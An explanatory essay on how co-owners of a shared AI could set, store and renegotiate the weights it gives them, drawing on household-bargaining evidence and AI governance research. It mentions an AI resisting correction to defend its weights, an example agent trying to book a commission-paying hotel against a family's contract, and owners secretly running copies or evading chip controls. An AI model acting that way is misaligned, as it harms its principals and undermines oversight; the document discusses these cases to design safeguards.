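*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, May 2026) studies how an AI can find the best plan for principals with different discount factors. It defines the best plan as the one with the largest sum of the principals' discounted utilities. This sum can include weights, since weighting a principal is the same as multiplying that principal's utilities by a constant.

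In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at a one-time cost of $1 million each, after which each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is two thirds and Bob's is one third. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars and follow from the paper's formula.

| When they expand | Alice's total | Bob's total | Sum |
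|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand immediately and Bob never would, but the sum is largest if they wait exactly two years. The AI has to count the years to do this. If it started afresh each year with equal weights, it would always decide to wait two more years, so it would never expand. An AI without memory could expand with a 25 percent chance each year, but the sum would then be only 13.67.

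Bahmani and colleagues prove that the AI never needs a memory more complicated than a counter. The best plan may favour less patient principals for a limited number of steps, but after that it always does what is best for the most patient one and uses the others' preferences only to break ties. A larger weight for Bob delays this switch but does not prevent it. If Bob's weight were ten times Alice's, they would expand after five years, and if it were a hundred times hers, after eight.

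An algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time as long as the discount factors aren't too close together. In tests on randomly generated problems with up to 2,000 states, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, and the algorithm worked with as many as 101 principals. Problems with very similar discount factors can be much harder. In one constructed case, two factors of about 0.5 differ by less than one part in a million, and the algorithm has to look about 166 million steps ahead before it can settle on a permanent plan.

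Plans without a counter are simpler, but finding the best one is NP-hard, even with two principals who receive identical rewards. This means that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

The plan is also hard for Bob, the impatient principal, to keep to. When the two years are up, he values expanding at once at $2 million and never expanding at $4.5 million, just as he did at the start. He agreed to the date when it was two years away, and now he has good reason to ask for another delay.

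## What households show about whether agreed weights are kept

Married couples also make long-term agreements that one spouse may later want to reopen. Economists usually model a couple as maximising a weighted sum of the spouses' two utilities. They have tested whether couples keep the weights fixed (full commitment), re-derive them (no commitment) or adjust them only when a threshold is crossed (limited commitment).

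Nobody can look up a couple's weights, so economists infer them from how the spouses spend money and how many hours they work.

### Telling the three policies apart

Suppose A and B are married and have 100 to spend between them in each of two years, with no way to save. Each spouse's utility is the logarithm of what they spend on themselves, so a spouse with a weight of 0.5 gets half the money. Either spouse could normally spend 30 a year if they left. In the first year only, A has the option to leave and spend 55 in each of the two years.

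| | A's spending in year 1 | A's spending in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment, starting from equal weights | 50 | 50 |
| No commitment, with the Nash rule applied each year | 72 | 50 |
| Limited commitment, starting from equal weights | 55 | 55 |

If A's spending changes in the first year, the couple did not commit fully. If it is still higher in the second year, after the offer has lapsed, they are also not simply bargaining from scratch each year. Economists therefore need to know how couples respond to both current and past events.

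Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2025), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labour supply*, turned this idea into a test that uses wages and working hours. Leaving taxes aside, a couple's best plan satisfies this condition for each spouse:

weight × displeasure of one more hour of work = wage × value of extra money to the household

If a spouse's weight rises and nothing else changes, that spouse works fewer hours, because the last hour worked has to be less unpleasant than before. A pay rise for one spouse should improve that spouse's fallback and may also raise their weight. The table shows how each kind of commitment would then affect a spouse's hours, with the household's income and wealth held constant.

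| Event | Full commitment | No commitment | Limited commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's wage rose this year | No effect | More hours | More hours |
| The spouse's own wage rose last year | No effect | No effect | Fewer hours |
| The partner's wage rose last year | No effect | No effect | More hours |

The table leaves out the spouse's own current wage because that wage also changes how much an hour of work pays, so its effect on hours can't be attributed to the weight alone. The researchers count only unexpected wage changes, since a couple could have allowed for predictable ones when they married. They predict each person's wage growth from facts such as age and education, and treat the remainder as a shock.

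Limited commitment also predicts the direction of the effects. A wife's past pay rise should give her more bargaining power and therefore more leisure, so if it led her to work more, that would count against limited commitment. An economist who checked only whether past wages had any effect would rule out full commitment and no commitment, and might then accept limited commitment because it was the only option left. Chiappori and colleagues checked the direction as well in their European study, so the data could contradict limited commitment.

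### Evidence from the United States, Japan and Kenya

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, ran the first formal test of this kind on American household spending data and strongly rejected full commitment. His test could not separate limited commitment from no commitment, because current events can change the weights under both.

A Japanese survey asked women how much their household spent on the wife, on the husband and on everyone together, and how each spouse used their time. Using these data, Lise and Yamada (2019), in *Household Sharing and Commitment*, found that when one spouse's wage unexpectedly rose relative to the other's, the weights shifted towards that spouse, but only if the change was large. The shift was twice as large in the year before a divorce. Both findings fit threshold adjustment, since a small change in wages rarely makes anyone want to leave. They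 would also fit couples who renegotiate but don't think a small change is worth an argument.

The weights did not move very far in Japan. According to a presentation of the study by Ozder and Ramos, about 78 percent of the variation in weights over the 20-year sample came from lasting differences between couples, and only 22 percent from changes within a marriage. The study traces the lasting differences to the time of marriage. Kocherlakota's theory implies that the original terms may eventually stop mattering, but they evidently mattered for a long time in these households.

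*Limited Insurance Within the Household* reports an experiment in Kenya whose results fit threshold adjustment less well. Researchers gave random payments to members of 142 married couples. Men spent more on themselves when they received the money, but not when their wives did. The payments were small relative to lifetime income and can hardly have made anyone consider divorce, so under threshold adjustment it should not have mattered who received them. Because the payments were random, they are in one way better evidence than wages, which also reflect people's choices.

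Theloudis and colleagues used US surveys from 1999 to 2019 in which the same couples answered questions every two years. They rejected both full commitment and no commitment, with p-values of about 0.001 or less. (A p-value is the probability of results at least this far from what a hypothesis predicts if the hypothesis is true.) A more detailed analysis, which also estimates how willing people are to change their working hours, gave weaker evidence against no commitment, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.052.

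In the main American sample, husbands worked more when their wives' wages rose, both immediately and two years later. Wives' hours did not clearly respond to their husbands' wages. Both spouses worked less if their own wages had risen two years earlier. Couples varied widely, and many showed no sign that wages affected their weights, as if they had fully committed to them.

### Fifteen European countries

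Chiappori and colleagues applied the test to 39,804 working couples in 15 European countries, using surveys from 2005 to 2019. They tested the hypothesis of no commitment in two ways. The first checks only whether past events matter. The second also requires the effects of current events to have the right sign. The table gives the p-values.

| Country | Full commitment | No commitment | No commitment, with sign | Limited commitment |
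|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Romania | 0.023 or less | 0.024 or less | 0.020 or less | 0.087 or more |
| Czech Republic | below 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.122 | 0.645 |
| Hungary | 0.061 | 0.066 | 0.110 | 0.989 |
| Spain | 0.066 | 0.031 | 0.053 | 0.418 |
| Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia, United Kingdom | 0.124 or more | 0.143 or more | 0.216 or more | 0.344 or more |

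Chiappori and colleagues conclude that they can reject both full commitment and no commitment in all but four countries. They can't reject limited commitment in any country, with Greece as a marginal exception. That count of four depends on accepting p-values of up to 0.10 and on using the older test of no commitment. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the evidence against both full and no commitment is clear in eight countries.

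Greece's p-value of 0.087 mainly reflects the spouses' ages rather than their wages. The test also assumes that a spouse who is younger than their partner has better prospects of remarrying and so more power, which should lead them to work less. Greek men who were younger than their wives worked more. The Greek response to past wages matched the prediction of limited commitment.

Failing to reject a hypothesis is weak support for it if the data are too noisy to reject anything. In the United Kingdom, for example, the researchers could not reject any of the three kinds of commitment. The individual estimates are better support. The study has 30 estimates of how a spouse's own past wage affects their hours, one for each sex in each country. Sixteen are statistically significant, and all of them show people working less the year after a pay rise.

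The partner's past wage gives much less support. Only four of the 30 estimates are significant, and one of those, for French men, has the wrong sign. A shift in power should affect both spouses, so if a wife works less after her own pay rise but her husband doesn't work more, something other than bargaining may explain why she works less.

The results also vary with the sample. Among couples with children, Chiappori and colleagues reject limited commitment in Greece, with a p-value of 0.045. When they add wage changes from two years earlier, which cuts the sample by 60 percent, the Greek data fit limited commitment well and the data from Cyprus contradict all three kinds of commitment. Seven countries still show the full pattern in that smaller sample: Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg.

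### How much the weights remember

The estimated effects of past wages are small. In most countries that fit the theory, a 10 percent pay rise in the previous year raises a spouse's weight by no more than 1 percent. In the compute example, raising A's weight by 1 percent relative to B's would increase A's share from 50 percent to about 50.5. The estimates for men in Italy and Luxembourg are larger, at about 2 and 3 percent, but too imprecise to rely on. The eight statistically significant estimates range from 0.15 to 0.9 percent. Chiappori and colleagues estimate that the change in weight alters working hours by up to 1 percent, well below the direct effect of a higher wage.

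The American estimates are smaller still. A 10 percent pay rise immediately raises a spouse's weight by about 10 percent, but a rise two years earlier adds only about 0.1 percent. Theloudis and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent higher weight in the previous survey makes a spouse's current weight only about 0.15 percent higher.

If a policy keeps the old weights until someone threatens to leave, they should persist much more than that. Taken literally, the American figure would mean that nearly every couple comes close to separating every two years, which is hard to believe.

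Measurement error may be part of the explanation, since Theloudis and colleagues note that errors in reported wages and hours push their estimates towards zero. The figure for a spouse's own current wage is also suspect in Europe, where the researchers calculate wages by dividing earnings by hours. If someone overstates their hours, their calculated wage is too low, which creates a false link between wages and hours. The tests therefore give good evidence that past events matter, but they don't show that couples follow threshold adjustment closely. Weights that respond mostly to current wages and slightly to past events would produce similar results.

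### When the law changed the fallbacks

Divorce laws change a spouse's fallback directly, whereas wages change it only indirectly. American states reformed their divorce laws at different times between the late 1960s and the 1990s, allowing either spouse to end a marriage without the other's consent, which had previously been required. Because no single couple chose the timing, economists can treat the reforms as natural experiments, comparing couples in states that had and had not changed the law.

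Voena (2015), in *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, studied how the reform affected couples in states whose courts divided property equally. Their household savings rose afterward, and fewer of the wives had jobs. An earlier version of the paper reports that savings in these states rose by about 20 percent more than elsewhere.

Voena interprets the change as a transfer to wives who had been receiving less than half of the household's resources. Such a wife could now leave with half of the property, without her husband's permission, so she had to get a better deal if she was to stay, which could include working less. The effect on saving was harder to predict, because people who may soon live alone have a reason to save more, but also a reason to save less if a former partner will take half.

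Equal division did not help every lower-earning spouse. The 2011 version, *Yours, Mine and Ours*, finds that when husband and wife already consume about the same amount, the one who earns less is better off if each keeps their own property. That spouse may need more than half of the savings to get through a divorce. Microeconomic Insights' *Divorce laws and the economic behavior of married couples* adds that separate property or a prenuptial agreement can reduce the distortions that equal division causes.

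These results show that the terms of a break-up also affect couples who stay together. The effects may be weaker for couples today. The American Economic Association (2015) notes in its research summary that newlyweds now tend to have more similar earning power than the couples Voena studied.

Raising children is probably a better parallel than saving is to an asset that a partner can't take back. Liu's *Fertility under Career Risk* models a couple who decide how many children to have before they know how much the wife's career will suffer. Once they know, they renegotiate how to share their income, and her lower earnings weaken her position. With the numbers Liu chose, the wife bears 80 percent of any unexpected loss, although the most efficient share would be 40 percent because she is more cautious than her husband.

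The couple in Liu's example therefore have two children, when they would have had three if they could have committed to how they would share the loss. They would also have had three if insurance had covered half of the unexpected loss. They face the same hold-up problem as A in the earlier example, which refused to convert its data centre for the shared AI. Liu did not fit the model to data, so the model illustrates how renegotiation could discourage shared investment but is not evidence that it does.

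### From couples to the owners of an AI

The household evidence is most useful for predicting what people do when nobody can enforce their agreement. Couples cannot legally promise never to divorce, so the tests cover only people who were always free to leave. Their failure to keep fixed weights is weak evidence about companies that could sign an enforceable contract. Two states sharing an AI are much more like a married couple, because there may be no court that either has to obey.

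The spouses also carry out their own agreement, so a household's weights change only when one or both of them behave differently. An AI's owners could instead leave the weights to the AI, which would keep applying them even after one owner regretted the deal. That owner could still withdraw or try to have the AI changed, but would have to act more deliberately than a spouse who works fewer hours.

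Weights should be easier to measure in an AI than in a household if they are explicit numbers, because the AI's owners could check a record of them. Inferring weights from a household's behaviour requires strong assumptions. For example, Botosaru, Muris and Pendakur (2021), in *Identification of Time-Varying Transformation Models with Fixed Effects*, estimated women's share of household budgets in Bangladesh by assuming full commitment, which the American and European tests reject. About half of the variation they found came from differences between households that they could not explain with their data.

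Behaviour can also change when the agreement has not. *Consume now or later?* examined households whose choices looked inconsistent over time and found that small differences in patience between family members could explain the choices of 98.4 percent of its sample. Influence may drift from one person to another under the original plan, as it may with principals who have different discount factors. This drift probably doesn't explain the wage results, because it would not depend on whose pay had risen.

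The studies of wages included only couples in which both spouses worked and who stayed together for at least three surveys in a row. Couples who separated because they could not find weights that satisfied them both dropped out of the sample, although they would have provided the most evidence about failed agreements. The results therefore show how weights move in partnerships that survive, and an AI's owners can't use them to estimate how often adjusting the weights would keep a partnership together.

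Spouses usually care about each other, and they often know roughly what the other earns. Theloudis and colleagues say their test doesn't directly apply to households where one spouse hides information from the other. Rival companies and governments hide a great deal, and no affection discourages them from using a better offer as leverage. Their weights might therefore follow current circumstances more closely than a couple's do, although the household studies can't confirm this.

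A marriage also has only two members, so it ends when one leaves. If one of five companies withdraws from a shared AI, the other four can carry on, and two companies can threaten to leave together. A test on couples cannot detect the effect of such joint departures, which Bold studied.

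## Making weights hold once the AI is running

The owners of an AI, unlike a married couple, have to put the weights somewhere in the system, and where they put them partly determines how firmly the weights hold.

### Where to store the weights

One option is to build the weights into the training objective. The developers score each of the model's answers with the weighted sum of A's and B's utilities, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside its neural network) until high-scoring answers become more likely. The finished model does not store A's and B's weights of 0.5 as separate numbers. Its behaviour may match equal weights only roughly, and changing the weights means training it again. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such retraining as costly. The expense discourages casual changes to the weights,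 but an owner with a large budget could still make them.

AI companies also set out priorities in written specifications. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that gives every instruction an authority level, which determines what the model should do when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. The chain is a ranking rather than a set of weights, because no benefit to a user can outweigh one of OpenAI's fixed rules. The specification is easier to change than a trained model. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an edit, staff from many departments approve the final version, and the company usually aims to keep the text up to three months ahead of what its models do. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, pointed out that whoever is at the top of the chain can change the other rules.

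*Claude's Constitution*, a similar document from Anthropic for its Claude models, acknowledges that their behaviour may not always match it. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the document gives little information about how Anthropic uses it in training. Co-owners of a shared AI would need that information before they could rely on such a document.

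A model may not follow even clear priorities. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared assistant as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, with weights that someone else supplies. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on simpler cases, such as a chief executive's instruction that conflicts with an engineer's. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 86 to 62 percent, while GLM-5.3, which had the best average score across all the tests, dropped only from 94.2 to 91.2. In another test, where models had to keep restricted information from users who weren't entitled to it, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 between the first and tenth rounds of conversation. Yang and colleagues did not test numerical weights such as 0.6 and 0.4, so these results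 don't show how well a model would follow them.

The third option is to apply the weights while the model is producing its output. Chen and colleagues built a system that does this for competing objectives without changing the model's parameters, so a user can alter the weights between answers. Before each word is chosen, the system rates the candidates on every objective. Each objective can add no more to a candidate's score than its weight times its rating. The system then favours candidates with high total scores but penalises straying from what the original model would have written, so its behaviour isn't exactly that of a weighted sum. The penalty is proportional to the number of objectives, so going from two to three increases it by half.

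The weights that are easiest to inspect are also the easiest to change. Owners who want to check the weights and keep them fixed would probably do best to store them outside the model and control who can edit them.

### Why a new model reopens the bargain

An AI that several owners share for decades will go through many versions. Each version needs data, hardware and approval from the owners, so a dissatisfied owner can gain leverage by withholding them.

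Retraining can also change how much each principal gets even when nobody changes the weights. Developers have to estimate the principals' utilities from data, and the scale of each estimate is arbitrary. Suppose that in the compute example, the new version's estimate of A's utility is twice as large as before, while B's stays the same. The weights are still equal, but the AI now gives A 80 percent of the compute. The owners could guard against this by keeping a set of test decisions with agreed answers, such as a unit of compute that the AI should divide evenly, and testing every new version on them. OpenAI publishes a set of test scenarios for checking its models against its specification, though no such set can cover every situation.

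A principal might cause such a shift on purpose. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that learns what several people want by watching them make choices, and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each person has a reason to choose misleadingly, but doing so gets them a worse result while the robot is watching. Fickinger and colleagues examined how far this loss discourages deception. Someone who gave misleading answers to a questionnaire before retraining would face no such loss.

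A principal's honest answers about what it wants may also change. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems help to shape what people want, so a new estimate of B's utility might partly reflect what the old version taught B to like. An AI that keeps learning can also drift without a new version. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that such an agent is not fixed when its principals hand over authority.

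The outcome of the bargain over a new version depends heavily on what happens if the owners can't agree. Suppose A and B share one unit of compute equally, which gives each a utility of 0.707, and a successor could do as much with one unit as the old model could with two. The table shows what the Nash rule gives them under two arrangements.

| If the owners can't agree on the successor | A's utility | B's utility | Weight on A |
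|---|---|---|---|
| The old model keeps running with equal weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The old model shuts down, and A can train a private one worth 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

In the second case, B ends up worse off than with the old model, although the new one is twice as productive. An agreement that fixes the weights only for the life of one model gives B very little protection.

### Agreements that the owners can reopen

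Raising one principal's weight means lowering another's, and the other principal can refuse. In the coin example, B would like to reopen the deal when the coin lands heads, but A would not. This weakens the common objection that whoever can agree to fix the weights can agree to change them.

Joint renegotiation undermines penalties that hurt both sides, as it does in village insurance. Suppose the contract shuts the AI off for a year if either owner burns shared compute to improve its fallback, and A burns 0.1 units anyway. Each owner could still get 0.671 with the AI running but would get nothing from it while it is off, so they agree to waive the penalty. If the penalty instead cuts A's weight to 0.4, A gets 0.526 and B gets 0.789, so B has no reason to waive it.

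Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, reach a similar conclusion about two parties who can renegotiate in every period, can pay each other, and cannot go to court. In their theory, the parties always agree on a plan with the largest total payoff they can sustain, whatever either has done before. A party that cheats gets a smaller share of the same total because it enters the next negotiation with a worse disagreement point. They also find that the total can depend strongly on how bargaining power is divided between the parties.

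The greater danger is an owner that can force a change without the others' consent. If A owns the data centre, A can threaten to switch the AI off, and B can make similar threats if it supplies the data or installs the updates. Sharing the costs doesn't prevent this. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that pooling compute to train a model redistributes the effort but not the power if one party then keeps the model to itself.

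Critch and Russell suggested modelling principals who keep some active control over their AI, and researchers have since worked on parts of the problem. Fickinger and colleagues let the principals act while the AI learns, and Yang and colleagues tested real models with conflicting users. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes how two AIs acting for different parties might make credible commitments to each other. None of these three papers covers the case where the owners of one AI demand new weights while it is running, so the closest theory still comes from work on wage contracts and village insurance.

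DiGiovanni lists several tools that AIs might develop, including ways to verify a commitment by inspecting a model's internal workings, and software that keeps the agreed terms separate from the conditions for renegotiating them. He also suggests an AI could make partial commitments early, for example by writing strong norms of impartial bargaining into a specification that others can audit. The owners of a shared AI might agree on how to bargain over future versions before they know what those versions can do.

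The same tools could make negotiations worse. In DiGiovanni's model, Alice may lock in a demand for 50 percent of a resource while Bob locks in a demand for 70 percent, and both then have to take their outside options. An owner preparing for a review of the weights could bind its own negotiator in this way.

Having an AI defend its original weights against its owners would also conflict with safety. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats an AI's willingness to accept correction or shutdown from authorised people as a basic safety property, which such an AI would lack. The owners can avoid this conflict by putting the protection outside the AI, so that any owner can stop it but changing its weights takes everyone's consent. An owner could still threaten to stop the AI when bargaining, although a principal who can leave and take vital hardware can already make that threat.

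### What an owner can enforce

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a small working example of joint control. Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran a safety evaluation inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that can prove which program it has run. Each side could approve or refuse every computation, and neither could see the other's private material. They used GPT-2, a small, old public model, in place of a secret one, and the evaluation took under two hours. Beers and Toner think a version for the largest models would need much more engineering but no new basic research. The trial did not test joint control over the daily running of a shared AI.

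Other forms of joint control remain proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests encrypting a model's parameters so that several parties must jointly authorise its release. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses splitting the parameters between owners so that none could run the model alone, and notes that little work exists on this. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a security processor in a tamper-proof case to every AI chip. The processor would enforce rules that only an agreed group of states could change.

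Hardware controls could show whether someone had replaced the approved model without permission, but not how the model balances A's interests against B's. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) studies checks on the amount of compute that countries use, which is much easier to measure than that balance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that run only jobs a verifier has approved and estimates that they are two to five years away. It warns that the verifier may need substantial access to the algorithms.

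*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead proposes checking each action, regardless of the AI's motives. The agent runs inside an isolated program called the Airlock, which carries out an action only if the agent supplies a valid mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI with a budget of €2,000 and a rule that every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The AI tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, but it can't prove that the hotel qualifies, so the booking fails.

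Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's rules hold even if the agent is malicious, provided the descriptions of its tools are accurate. They also checked the construction in Lean, a program for verifying proofs. Their paper covers one agent under one contract.

Weights are harder to write into such a contract than a budget is. To prove that an action maximises the weighted sum, the AI would have to show that none of the alternatives was better. A rule about shares, such as "each owner gets at least half of every job", would be much easier to check, but in the coin example it would reduce each owner's expected utility from 5 to 2.75. For situations they can describe in advance, the owners could instead write the plan itself into the contract, giving the whole job to A on heads and to B on tails, with an agreed procedure for checking how the coin landed.

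An owner that can't prevent a breach may still be able to punish it. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) proposes hiding identifying marks in a model, so that its community of owners can recognise a copy that someone is using without permission and confiscate that party's deposit. This deters only a party that values the deposit more than the copy.

### Comparing designs that allow some change

Most owners will probably want something between weights that never change and weights that the AI recomputes every time. The table applies five such designs to earlier examples. In the last example, C joins A and B with a second unit of compute.

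| Design | Expected utility for each principal in the coin example | If A could get 0.8 alone | C's share of the two units | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights with scheduled review | 5 | A leaves, unless a review comes first | None until the review | Single companies revise their own specifications; shared versions are proposals |
| Nash rule with both fallbacks frozen at 0 | 2.75 | A leaves | 0.67, if C's fallback also counts as 0 | Theory |
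| Weights that depend on listed events | 5, if the toss isn't on the list | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Small simulations of one version |
| Threshold adjustment | 5 | A gets 0.8, B gets 0.6 | Just enough to make C join | Theory, with partial support from households |
| Equal weights that change only by unanimous vote | 5 | B can offer A enough to stay | Up to 1 | Two-party approval tested on GPT-2; the rest is proposals |

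Freezing the disagreement point removes most of the reasons to waste resources on better fallbacks, because the AI ignores those improvements. But it doesn't recover what the principals lose by bargaining after the toss, and it preserves accidents of timing, such as A's advantage from a data centre that is now obsolete. The owners would also need threshold adjustment, in case A's real fallback became good enough to make A leave.

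A list of events is useful when the principals hold different beliefs, since the rule that shifts weight towards whoever predicted better is such a list. Critch and Russell proposed making the bets in a contract explicit, which might make it more attractive to both sides. The owners should avoid listing events that one of them can cause, such as A's building a data centre. No list is complete. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) takes up the idea that an AI's instructions are an incomplete contract, with gaps that its principals fill by watching and correcting it. This becomes difficult when the principals disagree about how to fill a gap.

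#### Reviews and votes

Scheduled reviews deal with unforeseen changes, but the owners will try to improve their bargaining positions before each one. In the compute example, burning 0.1 units before a review means a one-time loss of 0.036 for A, but under the Nash rule the resulting fallback of 0.3 gains A 0.079 a year until the next review. If reviews are rarer, the owners have fewer chances to do this but gain more each time.

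The most important detail is what happens if a review ends without agreement. Aarne and Petrie analyse this for the rules on AI chips, and much of their reasoning applies to weights. In their basic design, all the approving states must sign a change, and each set of rules expires after a period such as three months. If the chips shut down when the rules expire, any state can demand concessions in return for its signature. A state that has secretly found a way around the controls could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules.

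If an extension requires too few signatures, a small group could publicly accept the new rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its machines. An owner of a shared AI might likewise secretly keep running a copy with old weights that favour that owner. Chips could report which version they are running, but an owner might claim to have lost some in transit.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This can work for permissions, because allowing one user to do more need not restrict another, but it can't work for weights, because raising one principal's weight always lowers another's.

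Unanimity protects every principal from losing weight against its will, but lets any of them block a change that the others badly need. Majority voting avoids deadlock but makes the weights unstable. Suppose A, B and C share one unit of compute with equal weights, for a utility of 0.577 each, and any two of them can change the weights. Whatever the weights are, some pair can gain by changing them. For example, A and B can vote themselves a weight of one half each, which raises their utility to 0.707 each and leaves C with nothing. C can then offer A a weight of 0.6 and keep the rest, which raises A's utility to 0.832 and leaves B with nothing.

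A minimum weight limits the damage. If no principal's weight can fall below 0.25 without its consent, C keeps a utility of 0.426 after the first vote, and A and B get 0.640 each. Aarne and Petrie propose a basic set of computing rights that no vote can remove, which has a similar purpose. They expect major states to insist on a veto, though a state might accept majority voting if it were unsure enough whether it would be in the minority. Smaller states could join as a bloc with one shared vote.

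#### Letting in a new principal

Under threshold adjustment, the newcomer, C, gets almost nothing for its unit of compute because it can't use the unit elsewhere. If C could get a utility of 0.6 alone, it would receive 0.36 units, leaving 0.82 each for A and B. Under unanimity, the founders would accept any deal that left them their original half unit each, so C could get up to one unit if it bargained well. With a frozen disagreement point, the founders would have to negotiate a fallback for C, which wasn't there when they froze their own.

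None of these designs helps people who are affected by the AI but have nothing the owners want. Giving them weight would leave A and B worse off, so a unanimous vote would fail, and they can't threaten to leave an arrangement they never joined. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that deciding whose interests count is a continuing task for institutions, and that affected communities should be able to challenge the decisions. If the owners won't admit such people, a regulator or a court would have to require it.
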